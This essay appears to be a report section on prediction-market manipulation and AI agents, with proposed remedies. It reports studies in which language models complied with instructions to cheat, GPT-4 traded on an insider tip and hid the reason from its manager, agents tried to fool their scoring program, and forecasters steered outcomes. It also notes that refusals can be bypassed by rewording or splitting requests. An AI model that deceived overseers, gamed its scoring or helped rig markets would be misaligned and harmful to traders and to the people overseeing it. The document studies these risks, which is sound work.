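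Bettors on opposite sides have less to gain from cooperating than sellers do, because sellers can share the extra money that customers pay, while one bettor's winnings are the other's losses. Both bettors could still save money by agreeing not to manipulate the outcome, especially when the price is 50% and their efforts would cancel out. Agents that have learned to avoid price wars might also learn to keep such an agreement. Bettors on the same side all want the result to change, but each would rather someone else paid for it.

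## Whether AI agents manipulate when told to, and when not told to

A bettor who replaces three helpers with an AI agent avoids their wages and much of the risk of exposure, if the agent does the job. An agent might refuse dishonest work, as people sometimes do. It might also manipulate a market when nobody has asked it to.

An agent could manipulate an outcome without being told to if its principal tells it to make money and leaves the method open. A learning algorithm could also learn to manipulate by trial and error if its reward counts only profit. Only a dishonest principal would order manipulation, but a careless instruction or a badly chosen reward could produce it at a firm where everybody is honest.

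### Agents that receive an order

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions. It uses a standard test of cheating, in which a participant sees ten die rolls in private and earns one cent for each spot reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earns 60. Misreporting a roll is small-scale outcome manipulation, because the report determines the payout.

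In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents to report on their behalf. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to follow them. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Both human and machine agents nearly always followed instructions to report honestly. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%, while many of the human agents gave up money to report honestly.

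The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing, perhaps because tax evasion is a well-known offence and misreporting a die roll isn't. Across the two games, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

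A person who refuses to help manipulate an outcome becomes a potential witness, but a bettor whose model refuses can reword the request and try again. If a model complies 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, it will refuse three times in a row only about 6% of the time.

Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reports are dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls. They put each warning either in the developer's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best, but it usually didn't stop all the cheating. GPT-4, the oldest model, refused more often than not with any of the warnings, which had less effect on the newer models.

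These results suggest that warnings are a weak way to prevent outcome manipulation. Someone has to foresee a task to prohibit it specifically, and no company can list every chart, sensor and leaderboard that might decide a bet. A bettor who runs a model on a private computer can also leave the warning out.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often today's models refuse. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The stakes were also only a few cents, and the die-roll game had no obvious victim. Köbis and colleagues note that leading models had fairly strong safeguards against plainly harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or advice on committing crimes. A model might therefore refuse to rig a music chart for a bet, even if it would misreport a die roll. But a bettor could divide the work into requests that look harmless, such as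 one for a program that fills in forms and another for a program that plays songs.

### Agents with a profit goal and a free hand

Some people who wouldn't order an agent to cheat will give it a goal that leads to cheating. In an earlier part of the same study, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or passed the job to a machine in one of three ways.

| How people handled the reports | Share who chose honesty |
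|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The results were similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the machine and about half did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, which is easier to avoid by turning a dial towards profit than by writing out the lie in a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6".

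The die-roll game exaggerates this effect because lying is the only way to increase the profit, so anyone who turned the dial towards profit was in effect asking for lies. A trading agent can also make money honestly, and a principal who asks for profit may be hoping for good forecasts. The experiment is better evidence about people who already suspect that their agent will manipulate the outcome. A vague goal lets them benefit from the manipulation without writing down an order that a prosecutor could find.

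An AI agent can choose a dishonest method without being told to. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio, gave it an insider tip and put it under pressure to perform. It traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Köbis and colleagues cite this test as evidence that agents seeking profit may turn to insider trading spontaneously. However, the researchers had designed the situation to make the tip tempting, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test did not measure how often agents would do this in ordinary trading.

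More recent evidence comes from the OpenAI agents that tried to fool their scoring program in July 2026. Their score determined whether they had succeeded, much as a chart determines whether a bet has won. An agent trying to win a bet could find it easier to change the chart than to predict it. However, many of the OpenAI agents had no honest way to succeed because their tasks were impossible, whereas a trading agent can usually place a different bet or none.

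Commercial software designed to raise profits has also caused trouble. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that prompted drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages and raised fares. This is close to outcome manipulation, because the software changed the supply of cars that determined the price. They also mention a rent-setting program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker over the program in 2024. In both cases a company built the software to raise its revenue, so it is hard to say how much of the conduct came from the software and how much from its designers.

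### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Language models' training data includes text about market manipulation, but some simpler algorithms discover manipulation without any such data. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which tests many candidate strategies, keeps the most profitable, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. Each strategy was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

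Mizuta ran 15 million simulations, testing 10,000 strategies in each of 1,500 generations. The market had 900 other traders, who based their orders on the share's underlying value, its recent price trend and random noise. The algorithm's winning strategy was to buy heavily near the start, which pushed up the price. Traders who followed trends bought in response, so the price kept climbing after the algorithm had slowed its purchases. The algorithm then sold its shares to them at the higher price. This is the trade-based manipulation that Allen and Gale described.

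When Mizuta replayed a fixed series of prices, the manipulation disappeared, because the algorithm couldn't learn to push prices that didn't respond to its orders. The best strategy was then to buy while the share was cheap relative to its underlying value. Trading firms often test strategies on past prices in the same way, a practice called backtesting.

The experiment shows only that such learning is possible. Mizuta ran the whole process once, and every simulation within it used the same random numbers, so the algorithm could fit its 800 actions to one particular market. The other traders were also easy to influence, because Mizuta drew the weight they gave to recent trends from a range 100 times as wide as the range for the weight they gave to the share's underlying value.

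Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas give a more general result about market makers in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. Their model rewards an algorithm for increasing its wealth and penalises it for holding too many shares. The algorithm can place only ordinary orders, and no single action counts as spoofing, but it can still spoof by placing a large order on one side of the market and then an order on the other.

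Spoofing works in the model because other traders respond to the balance of orders, as they appear to do in real markets. The researchers' data for Apple shares in April 2023 imply that eager buyers bought about 33 shares a second when more than twice as many shares were on order at the best buy price as at the best sell price. They bought about 20 a second when the two sides were closer in size, and 9 when sell orders predominated.

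Cartea and colleagues worked out when spoofing is the best strategy. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof if its penalty for holding shares fell within a certain range. An algorithm more willing to hold shares spoofs more, because the main risk of spoofing is that someone trades against the large order. It spoofs less when the gap between the buying and selling prices is narrower. Since spoofing is the best strategy in this model, a more capable algorithm would be no safer.

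The model omits the expected penalty, which was the main deterrent for human spoofers. An algorithm accounts for fines and prison only if its designers include them in the reward. The Nasdaq figures may overstate how well spoofing works. Real news can fill the market with buy orders and attract eager buyers at the same time, so a false order might draw fewer buyers than a genuine surge in buy orders.

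Some of the conduct in the model might be legal. American law bans orders that a trader intends to cancel, but in certain situations the algorithm profits if its large order trades, because it can quickly reverse the position. It isn't clear that the ban would cover such an order.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which learning algorithms have information about an asset's value that the rest of the market lacks. If they compete, each trades heavily on the information, and the price soon reflects it. They all earn more if they all hold back, because the price stays wrong for longer. The algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level, although they had no agreement and no means of communicating.

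They did so in two ways. In markets with little random trading, the algorithms held back until a price movement suggested that a rival had stopped holding back, then traded aggressively. In noisier markets they became too cautious. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. He has a good point about the noisier markets, where excess caution alone explains the profits. The retaliation in the quieter markets is closer to how a cartel disciplines its members. The algorithms placed no false orders and changed no events in either kind of market, so the result is better evidence that algorithms can stop competing than that they will manipulate outcomes.

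In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Customers who choose a trading agent by its past returns could likewise favour one that manipulates outcomes, even if they don't know how it earned those returns.

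### Forecasters that can influence the event

An AI system that only makes forecasts can also have a reason to influence events. Its developers may reward it using a scoring rule, a formula that gives more points for more accurate probabilities. Under a "proper" scoring rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true estimate, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that do affect the outcome.

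One proper rule is the quadratic score. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecaster gives the first a probability of x, then

**score = 2 × (probability given to the outcome that happened) − x² − (1 − x)²**

Suppose a well-known forecaster predicts whether a charity appeal will reach its target. Donors prefer appeals that look likely to succeed, so each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of success by half a point. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which produces a 60% chance of success.

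| Forecast | Actual chance of success | Expected score | Expected score if the chance stayed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 100% earns 1 point if the appeal succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so with an 80% chance of success it earns 0.60 on average. That is more than the honest forecast earns, even though a forecast of 100% overstates the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The last column shows that the same exaggeration would lower the average score if donors ignored the forecast.

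The forecaster gains because predictable events earn higher scores. An honest forecast earns 0.50 on a coin toss and 1 on a certain event. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate but the event more predictable, and in this example the second effect is larger. If donors were half as responsive, the best forecast would be 65% and the chance of success would rise only to about 61%.

A bettor has to pay for fake streams, but here the forecast itself changes the outcome, so the forecaster spends nothing to influence it. The forecaster also has no preferred outcome and gains from whichever one it can make more certain, which can be a harmful one.

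Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, and in the researchers' formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82 under the quadratic rule, so the score gives the system no reason to choose the one that makes a run less likely. Forecasting that a run is certain would raise the chance of one to about 95% and score even higher, at 0.89.

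The researchers prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations. For events with two outcomes, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but the rewards are impractical. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their simulations.

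These results assume a forecaster that can accurately predict how people will react to its forecast and chooses the forecast accordingly. A system trained only on past events can't influence outcomes during training, because they have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that developers can get honest forecasts by holding the outcome fixed whenever they adjust the forecast. In their model, prediction markets give fairly accurate forecasts too, if each trader has only a small share of the market.

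### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a remedy for cases where someone uses forecasts to choose between actions. In its example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is just above 70%, these patients get extra care and most survive, but the forecast scores only about 0.18. If the forecast is exactly 70%, they get no extra care and 90% die, yet the forecast scores 0.74.

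The hospital could instead ask for the risk of death with and without extra care, and choose the option with the lower risk. An honest forecaster would say 20% with care and 90% without. The hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster would score 0.68. If the forecaster falsely said that 95% would die even with care, the hospital would withhold it and the forecaster would score 0.82. Nobody would discover the lie, because no patient would receive the care.

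Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. The hospital acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. If both forecasters claim that care is useless, either can gain by telling the truth instead. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest forecaster scores 0.68 while the other scores about −0.45, a lead of 1.1 points. A forecaster no longer gains by making patients' deaths more predictable, because that would raise both scores equally.

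In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, a model trained without this competition learned to steer its user towards predictable actions. Its forecasts became more accurate for the actions the user took but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete didn't learn to steer. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

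Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the same true probabilities, and he has not tested the method in a realistic setting. The method also depends on one decision-maker who can ask about each option separately, so it wouldn't solve the bank-run problem, where thousands of readers react on their own. It also wouldn't restrain a forecaster with money on the result. If the principal had bet on the patients' death rate, winning the bet could be worth far more than a point or two of accuracy.

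### From simulations to real markets

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that autonomous trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. It also warned that models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge. A model that bet on a fall in share prices and then tried to cause one would repeat Roger Duronio's scheme against UBS, though it might have enough money to move the price.

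The Bank cited no experiment or observed case for this warning. Hall (2024), a member of its Financial Policy Committee, had raised the idea a year earlier in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, and called his analysis "an extended thought experiment". He imagined a trading program named Flo that learns to amplify shocks because they offer the largest profits. Hall did cite Dou and colleagues on collusion, but their algorithms made money by trading too little, which is very different from causing a crisis. Mizuta's simulation comes closer because the algorithm widened the swings in the share price, but it had to move only a small artificial market.

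Hall said he was describing a future risk and had seen nothing of the kind in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with other institutions to simulate how trading agents might all react in the same way.

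The way firms have used AI may help explain why learned manipulation hasn't appeared. Many of the trading models the Bank described in 2025 predicted prices from historical data, and people supervised the systems that used them. Mizuta's algorithm didn't learn to manipulate when it trained on fixed prices. That protection would weaken if firms let algorithms learn from live trading, or from simulated markets that respond to their orders. It may not apply to language models at all, because they can learn how spoofing works from published court cases.

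The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because learned manipulation would be hard to recognise. Coscia's programmer could testify that he had been asked to program decoy orders, but an algorithm that discovered spoofing by itself would leave no witness or written plan. The suspicious trades in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts were visible in the price data, but they would have looked the same whether a person had planned them or an algorithm had learned to make them.

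## Ways to make manipulation expensive again

If a market's rules make manipulation unprofitable, nobody has to work out afterwards whether a person planned it or an algorithm learned it. Agents mainly make manipulation cheaper and easier to carry out. A venue can try to reverse this, or it can compensate by limiting what a bettor can win or making punishment more likely. Each of these remedies also burdens honest users.

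### Limits on what each person can bet

Hanson's 2006 chapter illustrates position limits with an employee who has a $200 stake in finishing a project. Suppose the stake is a bonus for finishing on time, and the employee bets that the project will be late. If his contracts pay $150 when it is late, he is $50 better off when it is on time. If they pay $250, he gains $50 by causing a delay. A limit below $200 therefore lets him bet on what he knows about the project without giving him a reason to delay it. The limit also makes the market price somewhat less accurate, because an employee who is certain of a delay can't move the price as far as his knowledge would justify.

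Strangers who bet on a music chart have no such bonus, so a limit on their contracts depends on the other deterrents to work. In the base example, a bettor who can manipulate the outcome for $500 needs more than 11,000 contracts to profit, so a limit of 10,000 would stop the scheme. If nobody could trace the bettor, there would be no expected penalty and the limit would have to be 1,000. If manipulation were also free, any limit above zero would leave some profit.

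A limit per person also works only if the exchange knows which accounts belong to the same person. Under baseball's $200 limit on single pitches, the bettors who allegedly promised $10,000 in bribes for one of Luis Ortiz's pitches would have needed 50 winning bets just to recover that money. An AI agent could easily operate 50 betting accounts unless the exchange required a different person's passport for each one.

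Position limits are hardest on people who may need a large position to insure against a real loss. Futures exchanges exempt traders who can show they have such a risk, and prediction markets could do the same.

### Paying forecasters never to do harm

Hanson's employee already had a reason to finish the project. A sponsor who wants forecasts could try to give every forecaster a similar reason by designing payments so that none of them ever gains from a harmful act. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) proved in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that this can be very expensive. In the worst case, the cost relative to an ordinary scheme grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

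Suppose a sponsor asks people one after another whether a project will finish on time, and pays each of them for improving on the previous forecast, using the quadratic score at $50 a point. Someone who lowers the forecast from 80% to 50% earns $39 if the project is late and loses $21 if it is on time. That person is therefore $60 better off if the project is late.

The sponsor can remove the temptation by promising the forecaster an extra payment if the project is on time. The size of the payment can't depend on the forecast, or people would change their forecasts to increase it. The payment therefore has to cover the largest possible temptation, which is $200 when someone lowers the forecast from 100% to zero.

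| Forecasters | Most the sponsor pays without the promise | Most the sponsor pays with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $225 |
| 10 | $25 | $2,025 |
| 100 | $25 | $20,025 |

The middle column assumes that the first person starts from a forecast of 50%. It stays at $25 because the sponsor pays only for improvements, and a hundred people can't improve a forecast by more in total than one person who gets it exactly right. The total promised does grow with the number of people, because each person needs a separate promise. If a hundred people shared a single $200 promise, each would have $2 at stake, and any one of them could still earn far more by delaying the project.

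Shi and colleagues found a similar overpayment when they restricted what the forecasters could do. A company could still save money by making the promise only to the few employees who can cause a delay. But on a public market about a music chart, anyone with an AI agent might be able to change the result, so the sponsor would have to pay nearly everyone.

Hudson's contest between two forecasters removes the incentive to sway a decision with a false forecast, but a forecaster who can delay the project could still predict a delay and then cause it.

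### Refusing to list a contract

An exchange can remove the reward for manipulating an outcome by refusing to offer bets on it. Macey and Enriques recommend this for what they call corruption-prone contracts, whose result a trader can materially influence, and they base their argument on life insurance. Someone who insures a spouse's life would suffer a real loss if the spouse died, but someone who insures a stranger's life would only gain. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 voided policies whose buyers had no such "insurable interest", which removed the motive for murder instead of relying on punishment afterwards. Insurance law also prevents a homeowner from insuring a house against fire for twice its value.

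Macey and Enriques think a ban is better than punishment when a contract gives people a reason to cause the event and the public would lose little without the contract. A market on a referee's next call produces a forecast that hardly anyone needs. Punishment is also unreliable for such bets, because a pitcher who misses the strike zone on purpose looks like one who misses by accident. Macey and Enriques would apply the same reasoning to bets on whether a named official will resign or whether a particular website will go down, since an engineer or even an outsider could cause the outage.

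They would allow some contracts whose outcomes a few people control. Businesses can use bets on the Federal Reserve's interest rates to protect themselves against a rise, and rigging the result of a reality show is fairly easy to detect. An exchange could also justify a doubtful contract by limiting positions, excluding people who can influence the outcome, or having the result independently verified. On the Pentagon's cancelled market in Middle Eastern events, they would ban a bet on a biological attack on Israel but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran.

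In June 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a similar distinction for sport. Federal law lets it ban event contracts that involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if they are contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains how it would decide whether a contract is.

| Bet | Likely to be contrary to the public interest? | Main reason |
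|---|---|---|
| Final score, winning margin or season record | No | Many people contribute to the result |
| A player's statistics over a whole game | No | No single act decides them, and odd play is noticeable |
| One pitch, shot or play by a named player | Yes | One player or coach can decide it |
| A named player's injury | Yes | It could reward people for hurting an athlete |
| A referee's decision | Yes | A few identifiable people decide under pressure |
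| A fight between players | Yes | It could reward people for provoking one |
| School sport | Yes | Governing bodies monitor it less closely |

These are presumptions, and the CFTC would also consider how an exchange monitors trading and whether the contract settles on objective data.

The proposal would exclude the bets on Emmanuel Clase's pitches, but it fits some other cases badly. Jontay Porter's early exits affected his whole-game statistics, and the college fixers' bribes affected winning margins. The regulator considers bets on both fairly safe because, it argues, cheating on them leaves patterns that an exchange can detect. Investigators caught Porter and charged the college fixers, but prosecutors say the college scheme had already involved more than 29 games.

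*Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) reports that the CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026 and that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, told a federal appeals court in a letter that the rule keeps the proposal's distinction and treats contracts on injuries, officiating, single actions, fights and school sport as contrary to the public interest.

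Havemann had a reason to emphasise what the rule permits. The court had ruled that Kalshi's sports contracts are sports bets, not federally regulated swaps. It relied heavily on an older version of the rule, which it read as a complete ban on gaming contracts. Kalshi plans to appeal to the Supreme Court. Until the courts settle this, states may be able to restrict sports bets that the federal rule allows.

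For someone with an AI agent, the gap outside sport is more important. Sieroty reports that sport fell from 91% of Kalshi's trading at the start of 2026 to 58% in November. A contract on a music chart or a leaderboard of AI models doesn't obviously involve gaming or any of the other four activities, so the new test may never apply to it. Exchanges do have a general duty to avoid contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". The regulator had addressed that duty in an advisory before the June proposal, according to the law firm Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*.

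Under both the rule and the argument from insurance, a result also counts as safer when many people determine it. That is reasonable for a baseball season but much less so for a music chart, because millions of listeners determine which song is number one, yet a single bettor can add half a million plays. Macey and Enriques's definition is broad enough to cover a contract on a chart, but their examples mostly concern an identifiable person, such as a pitcher or an official.

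### The case against broad bans

If American exchanges can't offer a popular bet, people may place it abroad. The CFTC counts that risk as a reason to allow a contract, because offshore venues are less transparent and harder for it to supervise. The argument is weaker for bets that few people care about. If only a small part of the trading moves abroad, the offshore market will also be thinner, and a manipulator will have less to win there.

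A broad ban would also remove useful forecasts, since somebody can influence almost any event. Macey and Enriques accept this and would not ban a contract just because someone could conceivably manipulate it. They cite legal scholars who would allow even bets on what a chief executive will say but would treat any manipulation of the outcome as an automatic violation. That approach preserves every market, but it depends on catching manipulators, and most manipulation of closing prices seems to have gone unpunished.

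The argument for a ban is strongest when one person can change the result cheaply and without being detected, and when the forecast is of no use to anyone outside the market. A market on a daily music chart nearly meets both conditions, although a record company might find the forecast useful.

### Settling more slowly

A venue that keeps a contract can change how it determines the result. Polymarket switched to a 60-second average, which made a last-seconds push only a sixth as effective and ended the signs of manipulation in its five-minute bitcoin contracts. A manipulator would now have to push bitcoin's price six times as far to get the same effect. If that means buying six times as much bitcoin and losing six times as much on each one, the push costs 36 times as much. A longer window may also help, as the fifteen-minute contracts suggest.

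An average is weaker protection for an online count. Suppose a song is 20,000 streams a day short of first place. A bettor who needs it on top for one day has to buy 20,000 streams, while one betting on a 30-day total has to buy 600,000. At the price of fake views in the 2022 NATO study, 600,000 would cost about €67. Even at a hundred times that price, the winnings from a large bet could cover it. The longer period still helps by giving the platform a month to notice the fake accounts.

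Honest traders may get a slightly different contract from the one they wanted. For example, someone who needs protection against bitcoin's price at noon has to accept protection against its average price over the minute before noon.

Kalshi could have avoided paying out on fake streams of Malcolm Todd's music by waiting a few days for Spotify to remove them. In the base example, with acting costs of $500, a review before payment removes the bettor's profit if it reverses at least 45% of manipulated results. If the bettor faces no risk of punishment, the review has to reverse at least 95%.

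The delay would cost most honest winners little. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting a week costs about ten cents on every $100. The delay would disrupt five-minute contracts far more, because money that could enter 2,016 windows in a week could then enter only one. It would also stop a manipulator from reusing a small amount of capital all day.

The review rules also need care. If a venue disqualified any song with fake streams, someone who had bet against the favourite could get it disqualified by buying fake streams for it. If the venue instead cancelled the bet and refunded everyone, a trader who was about to lose could recover the stake by buying some obviously fake streams. The safest rule is to subtract the fake streams and settle on the remainder, but the streaming platform would have to cooperate, and it may want nothing to do with betting.

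### Making fake accounts scarce

A platform can raise the price of each account or limit what one account can do, and the effects multiply if it does both. At 50 plays per account, half a million plays require 10,000 accounts, which cost about $2,600. If a chart counted only five plays per listener, the bettor would need 100,000 accounts, costing $26,000. If each account also cost ten times as much, the total would be $260,000.

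If a music chart counted only the first five plays of a song from each account, a fan could still play the song 50 times, but the last 45 plays wouldn't affect the chart. Blocking the account after five plays would be much more annoying and wouldn't protect the chart any better.

A chart could also count only paying subscribers. At $12 a month, 10,000 subscriptions would cost $120,000, more than the $95,000 profit that a $5,000 bet on Todd might have made. But free trials and family plans would reduce that cost, and the chart would leave out listeners who can't afford to subscribe.

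Governments can make accounts more expensive by regulating SIM cards. Phone verification costs far more in Japan and Australia, which require photo ID for SIM cards, than in Britain. In April 2025 the British government announced a ban on possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason, punishable in England and Wales by an unlimited fine. The Cambridge index of verification prices could show whether the ban makes British numbers more expensive. Even if it does, a manipulator can buy foreign numbers unless the platform requires a local one.

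Checking every user's identity would be more effective, but the objections are serious. In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year. Such thefts harm the people whose details leak and give manipulators real identities they can use to pass later checks. Many people have no official documents, and others, such as political dissidents, have good reasons not to give their names.

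Proof of personhood is meant to avoid some of these problems. An organisation checks that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, then issues a digital credential. The person can use it once on each website without revealing a name, and a well-designed system prevents websites from working out which of their accounts belong to the same person. The check can still be intrusive. Worldcoin scanned people's irises for this purpose, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting the scans there.

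People could rent their credentials to a bettor, but this would bring back a deterrent that agents had removed, the risk that an accomplice reports the scheme. If 10,000 people each charged $5, the bettor would pay $50,000 and have 10,000 accomplices. Even if each independently had only a one in a thousand chance of telling the authorities, somebody almost certainly would. A bettor could avoid accomplices by stealing credentials through infected computers, much as the operators of ZeroAccess used infected computers to click on ads. Personhood checks would therefore need to be difficult to pass by taking control of someone else's computer.

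### Making punishment more likely

From 29 January 2027, the CFTC will also require American exchanges to collect data on the identity of event-contract traders and to report trading through the system used for futures, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the rule as an alternative framework for certain fully collateralised contracts, in which traders put up in advance everything they could lose.

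Such records help identify the person responsible, which is the step that agents make hardest. If they raised the chance of identification from 25% to 50%, and nothing else changed, they would double the chance of punishment. Honest traders would lose some privacy, since a record of someone's bets can reveal their politics or financial trouble.

The records cover only the bet. For sport, the CFTC encourages exchanges to make agreements with leagues to report suspicious trading, share data in investigations and discuss new contracts before listing them. An exchange could make a similar agreement with a streaming service or a leaderboard operator. If either refused, the exchange would have a good reason not to offer the bet, because nobody could connect fake accounts to a trader.

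Identifying the offender isn't enough if the punishment is small. Macey and Enriques describe the order against George Santos, which found that he had tried to move the price by posting misleading messages about his plans to attend the State of the Union address. He had to give up $17,569.98, pay a $17,500 penalty, and accept a three-year trading ban. Leaving aside the ban and the publicity, those sums would deter only someone who expected to get caught at least half the time.

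An AI agent's provider could identify it with a digitally signed label, keep a record of whom the agent acts for, and disclose the name if a court ordered it to. A shop or streaming service could then admit labelled agents and treat other programs with suspicion. But a manipulator would remove the label and have the agent pose as a person. The scheme therefore helps only if the platform can recognise unlabelled programs, and most websites in DataDome's test let every automated visitor in. The scheme would also create a detailed record of what honest people ask their agents to do.

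AI companies can ban customers who use their models for manipulation, as OpenAI did with the accounts behind the Iranian influence campaign. A ban alone deters manipulation only slightly, because the bettor can open another account or run a model on a private computer. Reporting the customer to the exchange is a stronger deterrent, since the exchange already knows who placed the bet and can freeze the winnings. But to find such customers, the company has to monitor everyone's requests, and it will sometimes mistake a researcher studying bots for someone selling them.

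### What still works when acting is almost free

The table below applies several remedies to the base example, in which a bettor holds 20,000 contracts and interference adds $10,000 to their expected value. The first two columns of results include the usual 5% chance of a $100,000 punishment. The last column shows the results if nobody can trace the bettor.

| Remedy | Acting costs $500 | Acting costs $5 | Acting costs $5, no punishment |
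|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,500 | $4,995 | $9,995 |
| Puzzles that make acting ten times as expensive | $0 | $4,950 | $9,950 |
| Identity checks that add $5 to each of 1,000 accounts | −$500 | −$5 | $4,995 |
| Double the chance of punishment | −$500 | −$5 | $9,995 |
| Limit of 5,000 contracts | −$3,000 | −$2,505 | $2,495 |
| Review that reverses 80% of manipulated results | −$3,500 | −$3,005 | $1,995 |
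| No contract | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Puzzles that make an agent ten times more expensive to run fail because the agent still costs almost nothing. Identity checks work better because cheaper agents don't make passports or phone numbers cheaper. Doubling the chance of punishment is equally effective, but only if the bettor can be found.

Limits and reviews reduce the winnings whatever it costs to act, but in the last column only having no contract removes the profit. If a venue used both the limit and the review, an untraceable bettor would still have an expected profit of $495. That is hardly worth a person's time, but an agent could repeat the scheme in a hundred markets for $49,500. The bettor would need $50,000 for the stakes, and the venue would hold all of it until the reviews were finished.
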